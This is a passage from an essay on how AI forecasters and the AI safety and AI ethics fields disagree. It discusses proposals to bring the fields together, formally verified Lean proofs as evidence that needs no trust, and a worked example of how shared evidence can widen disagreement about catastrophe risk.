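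The two sides can also agree and be wrong. The signatories all thought that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and both sides will have been wrong if AI does so sooner.

### Proposals for safety and ethics researchers

The split between AI safety and AI ethics calls for different remedies because much of it concerns priorities. Roytburg and Miller, whose co-authorship figures suggest the two fields mostly work apart, recommend shared benchmarks and venues, and research that combines technical and social methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend "critical bridging", in which researchers work together on problems both fields already care about, such as opaque systems, irreproducible results, and weak governance.

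Neither proposal has been tested in anything like the forecasters' experiment. Both are most likely to work if the fields disagree because they seldom meet, since new links help in models where information fails to travel. If the fields distrust each other, a joint conference wouldn't help, because people would ignore the other field's results. A shared benchmark is more promising in that case, provided both sides agree in advance what a good or bad score would mean. It would not settle how to divide a budget between present and future harms, but the fields can work on Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's problems without settling that first.

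### Evidence that needs no trust

In mathematics, a skeptic can check evidence of AI's abilities without trusting the company that produced it. An AI system can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and someone who thinks the company exaggerates can run the checker. They still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem, but other mathematicians can check that too. In the model's terms, the discount is close to 0, as it is when Karl inspects Ian's records himself.

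A well-known commentator might see a run of such proofs and start to expect superhuman AI years sooner. One such case would show little, because it is easy to notice a famous person who changes their mind and overlook people who see the same proofs and don't. The commentator may also have listened to both sides all along, unlike Karl, who is cut off from one side's evidence. It would also be hard to tell how much being able to check the proofs mattered, since the commentator might have believed the same results on the company's word.

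Proofs like these are evidence about when AI will become very capable, not about whether it will be dangerous. Suppose two people each think there is a 50 percent chance of superhuman AI within ten years. One thinks such an AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 0.1 percent, so their overall estimates of catastrophe from this cause are 10 percent and 0.05 percent. A run of proofs that both fully accept then raises their estimate of the chance of superhuman AI to 90 percent. Their estimates of catastrophe rise to 18 percent and 0.09 percent, which are further apart, even though both people trust the evidence equally and agree about what it shows.
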